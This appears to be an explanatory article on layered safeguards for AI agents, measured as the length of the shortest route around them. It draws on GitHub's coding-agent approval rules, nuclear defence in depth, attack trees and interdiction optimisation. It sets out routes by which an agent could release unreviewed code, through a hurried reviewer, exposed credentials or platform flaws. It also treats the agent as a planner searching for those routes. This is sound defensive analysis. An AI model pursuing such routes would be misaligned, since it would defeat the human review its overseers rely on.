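# Layered safeguards that lengthen the shortest route around them

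## What a circumvention path is and how its length is measured

Safeguards on an AI system are measures that its developers and users put in place to stop it from doing particular harms. Some sequence of actions can usually get around them, and the difficulty of the easiest sequence determines how capable a person or machine must be to do so. Layered safeguards are meant to make the easiest sequence harder by changing the system's surroundings rather than the system itself. Nuclear engineers and computer security specialists developed most of these ideas well before AI agents existed.

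GitHub, a platform where programmers keep and share code, offers an AI agent called Copilot cloud agent that may write software but may not release it without approval. The agent can work only on a single branch, a working copy separate from the main program. To get a change into the main program, it has to open a pull request, a proposal that other people can inspect. It cannot approve or merge the proposal, so a human has to review and merge it. Some owners of code also require a set number of approvals for every change. In that case, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who gave the agent the task does not count, so someone else has to approve the change.

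Suppose the safeguards are meant to prevent the release of a change that no independent person has really examined, and count merging as release. Three routes lead to such a release. On the reviewer route, somebody approves the change without reading it properly. On the account route, the agent uses the credentials of someone allowed to approve and merge, which a flaw has exposed. On the platform route, the agent finds and exploits flaws in the software that enforces the approval rule. The reviewer route probably takes the least skilled work and is therefore the shortest by that measure, since it requires little more than an ordinary-looking change and a hurried colleague. It deserves to be taken seriously because, as *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports, some people ignore confirmation requests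 or click through them, and such a human check may create only the illusion of oversight.

A single setting can change these lengths. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets administrators count an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. If it is on and also applies to changes that the coding agent wrote, the reviewer route no longer has to pass a second human reviewer, though a person must still merge the changes.

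Each of these routes is a circumvention path, a sequence of actions that ends with the system doing what its safeguards exist to prevent. The path length is what such a path demands in a stated unit, and the shortest path is the one with the smallest length in that unit. Whoever or whatever looks for a path is the planner: the agent itself, or a person who works through it. A planner's reach is the greatest path length that it can find and carry out at a stated success rate. The margin is the gap between the length of the shortest path and the planner's reach. Write L for the smallest length among all the paths there are, and R(q) for the reach at success rate q. Then

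margin at q = L − R(q)

with everything in the same unit. If the shortest path takes ten expert hours and a planner can complete four-hour paths half the time, the margin at 50% is six hours. The same planner may complete twelve-hour paths one time in ten, and at that rate the margin is already negative. Which rate matters depends on how many tries the planner gets. At one in ten, 22 independent tries give about a 90% chance of at least one success, so a margin without a success rate attached says very little.

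L is the length of the shortest path, so making any other path harder does not increase the margin. The minimum is taken over all paths, known or not, so any analyst's figure for L is an upper bound, because the shortest path may be one that nobody has thought of.

Developers can widen a margin in two ways. They can limit the planner, for instance by training the model to give security priority in its reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among its model controls. Or they can lengthen the shortest path by restricting access to files, withholding credentials or requiring another signature. Layered safeguards take the second approach. They work even if nobody knows the planner's goal, but the planner's reach can grow while the path stays the same length.

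### Five units of length

The easiest way to measure a path's length is to count its steps. Security analysts draw an attack graph, a network of system states joined by the actions that lead from one to the next, and look for the route with the fewest links between the attacker's starting point and the target. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) uses this definition but acknowledges that it can be too coarse, since a countermeasure may make a network more secure without changing the smallest number of links. Steps also vary in difficulty, so a path with fewer steps can be harder to complete. Suppose that one path has ten easy steps, each of which works 95% of the time, and another has two very hard steps, each of which works 20% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, an attacker completes the ten-step path about 60%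 of the time (0.95 to the tenth power) and the two-step path 4% of the time.

Cost and expert hours both weight the steps instead of just counting them. Cost includes everything the planner has to pay for, including computing, equipment and labour. Expert hours are the time a skilled human would need for the whole path. Hours are convenient when the planner is an AI system, because researchers already express what models can do as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The planner's reach and the path's length can then be measured in the same unit. But it is hard to estimate how long a task takes when nobody has done it. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) review a similar metric, the average time needed to compromise a network. They find it more meaningful than abstract scores but dependent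 on an oversimplified model of how intrusions proceed.

They propose their own metric, which counts distinct unknown flaws, meaning weaknesses that have no fix because the defenders have not discovered them. They assume the worst case, in which nobody can tell which unknown flaws are likelier to exist, and ask how many different ones an attacker would need. In their example, an outsider wants control of an inner machine behind a firewall on a small network, which also has an outer machine that outsiders can reach. While the outer machine accepts login requests from anyone, three routes lead to the inner one, each with two exploits (uses of a flaw). On one route, both exploits use the same flaw in the login software, so the attacker needs only one unknown flaw. If the administrator restricts who may send login requests to the outer machine, every route needs two different flaws. The shortest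 route still has two exploits, so counting steps would show no gain even though the attacker now needs twice as many unknown flaws.

The count matters because an unknown flaw is usable for only a limited time before somebody discloses and repairs it, so an attacker will less often have two usable flaws at once than one. Wang and colleagues do not base their metric on an estimate of how much less often, because they consider the discovery of flaws a chaotic process. They do allow that the number required for safety should rise when more unknown flaws are available.

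The remaining unit is separate parties, meaning the people or systems other than the planner whose cooperation the path needs, whether or not they know what they are taking part in. For example, without GitHub's rule on approvals, a programmer who wanted to slip a change past her colleagues could have the agent write it and then approve it herself, meeting a requirement for one approval without involving anyone else. The rule means she needs another person, although the technical work hardly changes.

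The figures below are invented, but they show how the three routes to an unexamined release can change places.

| Route | Steps | Cost | Expert hours | Unknown flaws | Separate parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 10 | $6,000 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Account | 5 | $3,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Platform | 2 | $60,000 | 400 | 2 | 0 |

The platform route is the shortest by number of steps, and the account route is the shortest by cost. The reviewer route is the shortest by expert hours or unknown flaws, but it is expensive for its ten hours because it may take many attempts, each of which uses computing power. The account and platform routes tie for the fewest separate parties, since neither requires any.

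The best unit for measuring a path's length depends on what the planner lacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the best agents can now reliably plan and carry out long sequences of actions, so a path that is long only in easy steps offers little protection against them. An agent that works alone may find it harder to involve one more person than to run a hundred more commands.

### Defence in depth, from reactors to AI agents

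Layered safeguards took their most formal shape in nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually called INSAG-10, describes how they developed. Designers began with physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. Barriers alone did not give enough assurance because nothing protected them, so designers added levels of protection around them, three at first. After studies of severe accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979, the scheme grew to five levels to cover cases where the first three had failed.

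Level 1 is meant to prevent abnormal operation through cautious design and high-quality construction and operation. Level 2 uses control and surveillance systems to detect failures and bring abnormal operation back under control. Level 3 uses engineered safety systems and set procedures to contain the accidents that the designers foresaw. At level 4, the staff manage a severe accident that has gone beyond those plans, to stop it from getting worse and limit its consequences. Level 5 is the emergency response outside the plant after a significant amount of radioactive material has escaped. It reduces the harm from the release but doesn't lengthen the path to it, because the release has already happened.

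INSAG-10 sets two conditions that matter for any layered design. The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not undermine the next, and having several elements does not justify running the plant when one of them is missing. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) applies the same scheme to small modular reactors.

Outside the nuclear industry, the idea is better known through James Reason's comparison of defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). The layers can be engineered defences such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and control room operators, or procedures. Each has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and a hazard causes harm only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures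 are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, often unknowingly, and that may lie dormant for years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) shows that the model took about ten years to reach this form and owed a good deal to John Wreathall's direct influence.

The Swiss cheese model fits accidents better than it fits deliberate planning. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observed that the model draws attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action. A planner can look for a hole in the nearest slice and then for one in the next, so the effort of the search matters more than the odds of the holes lining up by chance. Part of Reason's account still applies. Because the holes move, a route that worked last week may not work today. A planner would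 also search for latent conditions, and Reason held that people can identify and repair these before anything goes wrong, which is seldom possible with individual slips. Chernobyl, his own example of active failure, was not wholly a matter of chance either, because the operators had access to several layers of safety systems and switched them off one after another.

AI developers have since adopted the approach. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe a shift from seeking one extremely dependable technique to combining several fallible ones. They cite Google DeepMind, which appeals to defence in depth against misuse of its models, and OpenAI, which lists it as a core principle. They argue for the shift because no single technique gives enough assurance where failure would be catastrophic, though the benefit of combining techniques depends on their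 not all failing under the same conditions.

The Frontier Model Forum groups safeguards for agents by the part of the system they act on. Model controls act on the planner by training the model to resist malicious instructions, while the other safeguards act on the path. Fixed limits on files and network connections restrict what the agent can reach and how far damage can spread. Classifiers, which are models trained to flag attacks, lower an attacker's success rate but can't guarantee that every attack fails. The harness, the software that runs a model through a multi-step task and passes its actions to tools, lets operators log, check and stop those actions. Controls on tools keep unvetted software away from real data, and requests for human confirmation mean someone can catch a mistake before it becomes irreversible.

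### Lengthening a path and removing it

Some safeguards lengthen a path and others remove it. *SPEAR* (2025), a method for evaluating network security with planning software, treats these as separate requirements. A user can require that no attack path reach the target, or ask for changes that increase the number of attacks on the shortest path. The difference matters when planners improve. If no connection exists between an agent and the machine that releases software, a path through that connection has no length to measure, and even a more capable planner can't use it. A long path protects the machine only until some planner can handle a path of that length.

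A filtered connection can still be part of a route. GitHub puts a firewall between its coding agent and the internet, but the firewall always lets through some hosts that the agent needs for its work with GitHub. Wang and colleagues keep even blocked connections in their model because a flaw in the firewall may open them again. In their small network, the blocked link from the outside to the inner machine is part of one of the three routes. The block is useful because an attacker on that route needs one more unknown flaw, but it doesn't remove the route.

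Removing one path also leaves the others open. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, discusses attempts to forbid an AI system's bad behaviours one at a time. It argues that when a search for the best option is blocked, the search tends to settle on the most similar option still open, and that outside simple games nobody can be sure of having listed all the similar options. Likewise, after a path is removed, L becomes the length of the next-shortest path, which may be barely longer. The essay recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. GitHub follows this pattern by giving its agent one simple way to send changes to one branch, and no direct use of the wider set of commands.

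Removal is most effective when it takes away something that a whole group of paths needs. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a rule for agents that might leak private data to an attacker who has planted instructions in, say, an email. The attack needs an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these abilities closes every path of that sort, including those no analyst has drawn. Removal also makes a system less useful, so *SPEAR* scores a network on both the attack paths that disappear and the legitimate connections that remain. A coding agent with no network connection could not download the components its programs depend on, so GitHub by default allows access to a recommended list of sites.

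## Attack trees and the cheapest route

The three routes to an unexamined release fitted into a small table, but real systems have far more routes, and many branch partway or need several things at once. Security analysts keep track of them with an attack tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful goal and breaks it into smaller goals until only single actions remain. They estimate how hard each action is, then use a few simple rules to calculate the length of the shortest route. Engineers had long used similar diagrams to study how machinery fails, and Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) popularized the method in computer security.

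Schneier's first example is a safe. The root, at the top of the diagram, is the goal of opening it. The four branches below the root are picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these will do, so the root is an OR node. Eavesdropping, one way to learn the combination, is an AND node because the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. The leaves are the actions that the analyst does not break down further.

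To find the cheapest attack, the analyst writes a cost on every leaf and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose any one of them. An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker has to complete them all. The value at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack in the tree. Schneier applies the same procedure to yes-or-no values, such as whether an attack needs special equipment. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) sets out matching rules for several other measures.

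| Value on the leaves | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or expert hours | Smallest child | Sum of the children |
| Elapsed time, with actions in parallel | Smallest child | Largest child |
| Skill needed | Smallest child | Largest child |
| Probability of success | Largest child | Product of the children |
| Special equipment | Needed only if every child needs it | Needed if any child needs it |

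The probability rule gives the success rate of the single attack most likely to work. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a thief who wants someone's PIN. Stealing a notebook works 7% of the time. The alternative is a cryptographic attack with two steps, which work 95% and 1% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives just under 1% for the whole attack, so the root of the tree gets the notebook's 7%. The multiplication assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently.

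Analysts can also combine values, such as an attack's cost and whether it needs special equipment. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him instead. Schneier's tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, shows a similar result. People worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, but doubling it made no difference at the root, because there were many easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption.

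### A worked example in hours

Suppose an AI agent could reach a harmful goal by route A, B or C, and an analyst has estimated how many expert hours each action (a leaf of the tree) would take. Route A needs three actions, which take 6, 4 and 10 hours, for a total of 20. Route B needs two, which take 5 and 7 hours, for a total of 12. Route C needs one action, which takes 3 hours. The root's value is the smallest of these totals, so the shortest path is route C, at 3 hours.

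The defenders remove C, which leaves B as the shortest route at 12 hours. They then add a safeguard to B that takes 8 hours to get past, so both remaining routes take 20 hours.

Later, somebody notices that the 6-hour action on route A gives the attacker a login that also accomplishes the 10-hour action. The analyst had estimated the 10 hours as if the attacker didn't already have the login. Route A therefore takes 6 + 4 = 10 hours, and the system is half as strong as calculated.

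| Stage | A | B | C | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 20 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| After removing C | 20 | 12 | – | 12 |
| After adding 8 hours to B | 20 | 20 | – | 20 |
| After discovering the shared login | 10 | 20 | – | 10 |

The mistake did no harm while C was open, since the shortest path took 3 hours either way. Once C was closed, A was already shorter than B, so adding 8 hours to B did not lengthen the shortest path. Against a planner with a reach of 15 hours, the defenders would have thought their margin was 5 hours when it was actually minus 5.

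### What a tree stands for

Schneier presented his rules informally, and *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) worked out what they assume. In the paper, a tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a multiset of actions, a collection in which order doesn't matter but the same action can appear more than once. A leaf stands for one attack with one action. An OR node stands for the set of all its children's attacks. An AND node stands for every attack that can be made by merging one attack from each child, so if it has two children with two attacks each, it stands for four attacks.

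The analyst's first version of the worked tree represents three attacks, one for each route. Two trees whose branches are arranged differently are equivalent if they represent the same attacks.

This definition provides a way to check the rules. An analyst could list every attack in a tree, add up the cost of each and pick the lowest. Working upwards from the leaves is a shortcut, and it is correct if it always gives the same answer as the full list. Mauw and Oostdijk show that it does if the operations at the OR and AND nodes don't depend on the order or grouping of the children, and if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. For cost, this last condition is

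x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

The condition lets the analyst choose the cheaper of y and z without knowing what else the attack requires, because adding the same x to both can't change which is cheaper.

Some reasonable questions fail the test. Mauw and Oostdijk give the example of finding the cost of blocking every attack in a tree. An AND node should take the smallest cost, because blocking any one action stops the attack. An OR node should take the sum, because the defender has to block every alternative. If an attack needs x together with either y or z, and blocking them costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively, working up the tree gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. Listing the two attacks and adding the cheapest defence for each gives min(5, 3) + min(5, 4) = 7. The two calculations cover the same attacks but give different answers, so the rules are inconsistent.

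Mauw and Oostdijk also examine Schneier's suggestion of filtering a tree, for instance to show only attacks that cost less than $100,000. Such filters are safe because an attack within the budget cannot contain a part that exceeds it. An analyst can therefore remove every branch that is too long for a planner to handle and study the rest.

### Why shared leaves cause trouble

None of this corrects the figure for route A. When an action appears twice in a multiset, the total counts it twice. That is right for a burglar who has to force two locks, but using a login a second time should add nothing. Mauw and Oostdijk note that they could have used ordinary sets, in which nothing appears twice, but that the rules would then also have to leave a value unchanged when it is combined with itself. Addition doesn't do this, because 6 + 6 is 12.

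As a result, the usual rules give the wrong total even if the analyst knows about the login. If she redraws route A so that a single 6-hour leaf serves both purposes, working upwards still counts that leaf twice and gives 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 hours instead of 10. Counting an action twice never lowers the calculated cost or hours of an attack, so with these measures the error can only make the system look safer than it is.

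When branches share a leaf, calculating costs node by node can also miss the cheapest attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a small tree in which the attacker has to meet two requirements. Action a or b meets the first, and b or c meets the second. If a and c cost 3 each and b costs 4, taking the cheaper action at each OR node selects a and c, and adding their costs at the AND node gives 6. But b alone meets both requirements for 4.

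An action that isn't worth taking for one branch alone may therefore be worth taking if it also helps in another, so a program can't make these choices separately. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches can share leaves, even if the tree contains only AND and OR nodes. A fast method for every such tree would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

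The problem does not affect some measures. If the value is the skill an attack requires, an AND node takes the highest value among its children, so counting the same child twice changes nothing. The same holds for elapsed time when the attacker can carry out actions in parallel. For costs, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which often compactly represents every combination of actions that succeeds. They can also speed up the calculation by separately analysing any part of the tree that shares nothing with the rest.

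*Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) surveys other solutions. Kordy and Wideł developed an exact method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree but exponentially with the number of repeated actions, so it can handle a large tree with little repetition. Buldas and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound. They divide the figure for a repeated action among the places where it appears, then apply the ordinary rules. Dividing the 6-hour login into 3 and 3 gives 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 hours for route A, which is correct here. In other trees the bound may be too low, but that is the safer error for a defender.

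Tracking damage as well as cost makes the analysis harder. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) looks for the attacks that do the most damage at each level of cost. For trees without shared nodes, its method takes less than a tenth of a second on problems that would otherwise take hours. Trees with shared nodes need integer programming, a slower and more general technique, and the problem remains open when their actions also have probabilities of success.

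All of these methods need someone to mark the repeated actions first. In the worked example, the two actions had different descriptions and estimates, so no algorithm would have detected that one login covered both. The login is a small example of a common cause, which can defeat several layers in the same way.

### Trees with motives and countermeasures

Attackers consider more than cost. Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, give each leaf four values: its cost, its probability of success, and the penalties that the attacker can expect after a success and after a failure. The tree as a whole has a gain, which the attacker receives for reaching the root. If S is a set of actions that could reach the root, then

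outcome(S) = p(S) × gain − expenses(S)

where p(S) is the probability that enough of the actions succeed, and the expenses are the costs plus the expected penalties. The attacker chooses the set with the highest outcome, or does not attack if every outcome is negative.

In one of their examples, the attacker needs action C together with either A or B. Each action costs 1,100 and works 80% of the time, and the gain is 10,000. Trying A and C succeeds 64% of the time, for an average profit of 6,400 − 2,200 = 4,200. Adding B as a backup raises the success rate to 76.8% and the average profit to 7,680 − 3,300 = 4,380. Paying for the backup is therefore worthwhile, but a rule that picks one child at each OR node excludes that option.

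An earlier and faster method by Buldas and colleagues picks one child at each OR node. When Jürgenson and Willemson compared it with the exact method on randomly generated trees, the two found the same best attack in only 17.4% of them. The faster method never overestimates the attacker's outcome, so it can show that a system is too weak but not that it is safe. The exact method is impractical for trees with many more than 20 leaves. It also assumes that the attacker carries out every planned action, even after a failure that makes the rest pointless.

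Multi-parameter trees help predict whether someone would choose to attack, which is separate from whether they could succeed. They are probably less useful when the attacker is an AI agent, because it is hard to know what the agent would count as a gain or a penalty.

Attack-defence trees add safeguards to the diagram. In the version that Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer describe in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (2012), any node can have a child from the opposing side that counters it, and that child can have its own counter. In their example, an insider can attack a server using an internal connection and a colleague's credentials, a thief can steal the machine, and an outsider can attack over the network unless a firewall prevents it. If every action is feasible and the firewall works, the outsider fails, but the attack is still possible because the firewall doesn't stop the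 insider or the thief.

This notation makes it easier to see whether a safeguard removes a route or lengthens it. Any way past the safeguard appears as a further attack node, and the effort it takes lengthens the branch. In the worked example, the 8 hours on route B would be one such node. An analyst who leaves the space under a safeguard empty is claiming that nothing can defeat it, and others can challenge that claim.

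Kordy and colleagues also found that people often try to use such trees to answer questions that are too vague. For example, "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" could refer to the attacker's costs or the defender's, and to the minimum, maximum or average. Each version needs its own rules for calculating values at the nodes.

### How reliable the trees are

Schneier recommended drawing a tree, giving it to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He accepted that an attack could always have been forgotten. Wideł and colleagues call drawing trees by hand "tedious and error-prone", but give no error rate. There seems to be little evidence on how many routes analysts miss, or on whether two analysts would draw similar trees of the same system.

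In an experiment with 25 people, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) found that participants understood the notation of attack-defense trees well (*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*). But a finished tree can be easy to read and still lack the shortest route, which matters a great deal when defenders choose which routes to lengthen.

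Some researchers prefer to have software generate the tree from a formal model of the system. According to *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023), this can give mathematical assurance that the tree is complete, because the software exhaustively explores the possible combinations of attacks and system behaviour. The assurance covers only what is in the model, so if the modeller forgot a connection, the tree will lack every attack that uses it.

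Language models can now draw attack trees as well. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a system for cars in which one model-based agent builds small sub-trees and another merges them into a full tree for each threat. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) tested their own system at Amazon Web Services, which reads an application's source code and draws attack trees. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, it produced 100 trees for seven sample applications. The trees scored 0.64 on average, on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. When the same model did all the work in one call, its trees scored 0.59, and it found an average of 87 attack steps per application instead of about 240. The full system took about nine minutes and cost just under $8 per application.

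A panel of language models produced those scores. Human experts could review the ratings afterwards, but the published figures are the panel's. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that models may share blind spots with the model whose work they rate. The panel also judged completeness from a description of each application, without a list of known routes. The scores therefore give little indication of how often the shortest route was missing.

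The system's estimates for individual steps are weaker still. It assigns each step a probability of success, based partly on how closely the step's wording matches an entry in a catalogue of known attack techniques. The panel considered only 29% of the matches defensible. The system also draws a separate tree for each threat in parallel, so it models a compromised account twice if that account makes two threats possible. Its final report identifies some overlaps, but anyone who simply joined the trees and added up the costs would repeat the mistake in route A.

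Other tests concern attack paths and attack graphs, which are closely related to attack trees. In *CVE2AP* (2026), models turned descriptions of known flaws into attack paths for planning software. At best, 86.9% of the results had valid syntax, and the software could solve 78.6%. Their content scored 53.8% on a measure of text similarity but 93.1% when a language model acted as the expert, so the score depends heavily on the grader. *GARAGE* (2026) had models draft attack graphs for cars and found that the models could produce high-level scenarios but needed human experts for the low-level details. An analyst needs those details to estimate how many hours a leaf will take and to notice when two leaves are the same action.

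## Choosing which routes to lengthen

A defender with a limited budget has to work out which measures would lengthen the shortest path the most. An attack tree is a poor guide because it doesn't record what the attacker has already gained, which is why the analyst in the worked example twice counted the effort of obtaining one login. In an attack graph, each node is a state that includes those gains, so an attacker who has the login can use it in every later action without obtaining it again.

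Phillips and Swiler (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed an early version for computer networks. A state in their graph combines the machines the attacker has reached, the level of access there, and the effects of the attack so far. Each link represents an action and has a weight, such as the time or effort the action takes. Software builds the graph from a library of attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. It joins any steps whose conditions hold, so a path may be an attack that nobody has described as a whole. Letchford and Vorobeychik (2013), in *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, list Sheyner and colleagues (2002) among those who later automated the construction of attack graphs. Sheyner and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of attacks a defender must prevent to keep the attacker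 from the goal.

The drawback is size, because a system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) assume that no action an attacker takes interferes with any other. The attacker then never loses anything already gained, so an analyst can record the gains without tracking every combination of them. They consider this assumption reasonable for many networks, but it fails if one action triggers an alarm that blocks the next.

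Researchers have also disagreed about whether the shortest path is the right measure. Phillips and Swiler report that Ortalo and colleagues preferred the mean effort of attackers who explore a network without knowing its layout, but could not always calculate it, even for fairly small graphs. Phillips and Swiler instead looked at all the paths nearly as short as the shortest, since the weights are only estimates. Mean effort may better describe a clumsy intruder, but the shortest path is the more cautious measure against a planner that searches well, because wandering only adds to the effort.

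### The best use of a budget

Operations researchers call the defender's problem shortest-path interdiction. In most of their work, the person who interdicts is the one attacking a network, for instance to cut an enemy's supply lines. Here the network consists of attack routes, and the defender does the interdicting. The problem is to find

M(B) = max over x of [ min over p of Σ (cₐ + dₐxₐ) ], subject to Σ rₐxₐ ≤ B

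In this formula, a is a link in the graph and cₐ is its present length. Each unit of hardening the defender buys for the link adds dₐ to its length and costs rₐ. The number of units bought is xₐ, x is the full list of these choices, and B is the budget. The path p runs from the attacker's starting point to the goal. The first sum covers the links on that path, and the second covers every link in the graph. M(B) is the greatest length the defender can give the shortest path in the model within the budget. The minimum is inside the maximum because the attacker chooses a path after seeing what the defender has done.

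If three separate routes take 3, 4 and 9 hours, and one unit of budget adds 5 hours to one route, the first unit should go to the 3-hour route. That route then takes 8 hours, but the shortest route now takes 4 hours because the second route hasn't changed. Spending a second unit there lengthens it to 9 hours, so the shortest route takes 8. The table continues the calculation and also gives the result if the defender can split a unit between routes.

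| Budget | Shortest path, whole units | Shortest path, divisible units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 13.7 |

Now suppose that the first two routes share a step. Spending one unit on that step lengthens both, to 8 and 9 hours, so the shortest route becomes 8 hours for half the money. Spending two units on the shared step and one on the third route raises the shortest route to 13 hours, which takes five units when the routes are separate. For the coding agent on GitHub, requiring a second approval for every change strengthens a shared step. It lengthens the reviewer route, which now requires getting past two people, and the account route, which now requires two people's credentials, but it doesn't lengthen the platform route.

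### Why whole units are harder

When units can be divided, each unit in the table adds no more to the length of the shortest path than the one before. This holds for every graph as long as the added length is proportional to the money spent. If a defender averages the spending on each measure across two affordable plans, the resulting plan is also affordable, and its shortest path is at least as long as the average of the two plans' shortest paths. So if no small shift of money improves a plan, no other affordable plan is better.

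The number of paths can still be enormous, but nobody has to list them. Give each state v a number u(v), and require for every link a from state v to state w that

u(w) − u(v) ≤ cₐ + dₐxₐ

Adding up these inequalities along any path cancels the numbers for the states in between, leaving u(goal) − u(start) no greater than the length of the path. Since this is true of every path, the largest possible difference is the length of the shortest one. Maximising that difference within the defender's budget is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even when it is large. Fulkerson and Harding (1977), in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, showed that the calculation is equivalent to finding a minimum-cost flow through a network, for which fast methods already existed.

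This may not hold when measures are sold only in whole units, because the defender can't buy half of one and half of another. The gains in the table then become 1, 4, 1, 0 and 4 hours. A defender who judged each purchase by its immediate effect would stop after the third unit, since the fourth adds nothing, and would miss the 4 hours that the fourth and fifth add together. In a large graph, many measures may add no time without certain others. The problem is NP-hard, like finding the smallest attack in a tree with shared leaves, and every known method may need a search that grows exponentially with the number of measures.

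Two papers on a related problem show how much the type of measure affects the difficulty of finding a solution. In both, somebody alters a network so that a chosen path becomes the shortest. *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) allows links to be lengthened by any amount and gives a method that is fast even in the worst case. In *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2022), links can only be cut. Each cut eliminates every path that uses the link, and the task is to find the cheapest set of cuts that eliminates all competing paths. Miller and colleagues prove that no fast method can always come arbitrarily close to the lowest cost unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their fast method finds a solution that costs at most a certain multiple of the lowest cost, and this multiple grows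 slowly with the size of the problem.

Defenders can still often solve the whole-unit problem in practice. In *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, Israeli and Wood (2002) handle measures that either destroy a link or lengthen it. They build on a standard technique that alternates between two easier problems: choosing the best measures against a short list of paths, and finding the shortest path that those measures leave. The program adds each new path to the list and repeats both steps, stopping when the new path is no shorter than the shortest listed path under the same measures. Their improved versions ran orders of magnitude faster than solving the full problem directly.

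Miller and colleagues compared their exact method for lengthening links with a simple rule that keeps lengthening whichever route is currently shortest. The exact method often needed only about half the budget. The tests used artificial networks and real ones such as roads and a power grid, but no attack graphs, so the saving for a security team could be quite different.

### An attacker that makes its own plans

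Letchford and Vorobeychik model the attacker as a planning program instead of starting from a ready-made graph. The attacker begins with a set of facts, such as what equipment it has, and a set of actions. Each action requires some facts to be true and makes others true or false. Every goal has a value to the attacker and every action has a cost, and the attacker carries out the plan with the greatest value after costs. The defender moves first, choosing measures that each have a cost and remove one or more actions. The attacker then makes the best plan it can with the actions that remain.

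This setup is more general than shortest-path interdiction because the attacker can switch to another goal, or give up if no plan is worth its cost. It is also harder to solve. Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when each measure removes a single action, and computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Their method resembles Israeli and Wood's. It chooses measures against the plans found so far, uses planning software to look for a better plan that survives them, and repeats until there is none.

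In one example, an attacker wants to get into a database and alter a website, and can use both physical and electronic means. The best defence blocks several actions but still leaves the attacker with a workable plan. The costs are arbitrary, but the result makes sense because a defender who weighs the cost of measures against the harm they prevent will stop buying them when the next one costs more than it saves. The best defence by this standard may therefore still be insecure, and a defender who cannot tolerate the harm must assign it a value high enough to justify preventing it.

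Letchford and Vorobeychik tested the method on 20 problems from a planning competition, with between 46 and 490 possible actions. With fast planning software, it solved all but one in 10 to 100 seconds. A simpler method that blocks one goal at a time did almost as well for the defender, unlike the simple rule that Miller and colleagues tried. This is probably because the method computes a new plan for the attacker before choosing each measure, so each choice reflects where the attacker would go next. In *Plan Interdiction Games*, Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) later applied the approach to software flaws and found that repairing relatively few well-chosen flaws can greatly reduce a network's exposure.

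The model can also handle actions that sometimes fail. If an attacker can repeat an action without limit, an action that takes C hours per attempt and works with probability P takes C/P hours on average. A filter that stops three out of four attempts at a 2-hour action therefore raises the average time to 8 hours, if each attempt has the same chance of success and failures have no consequences.

### Routes missing from the model

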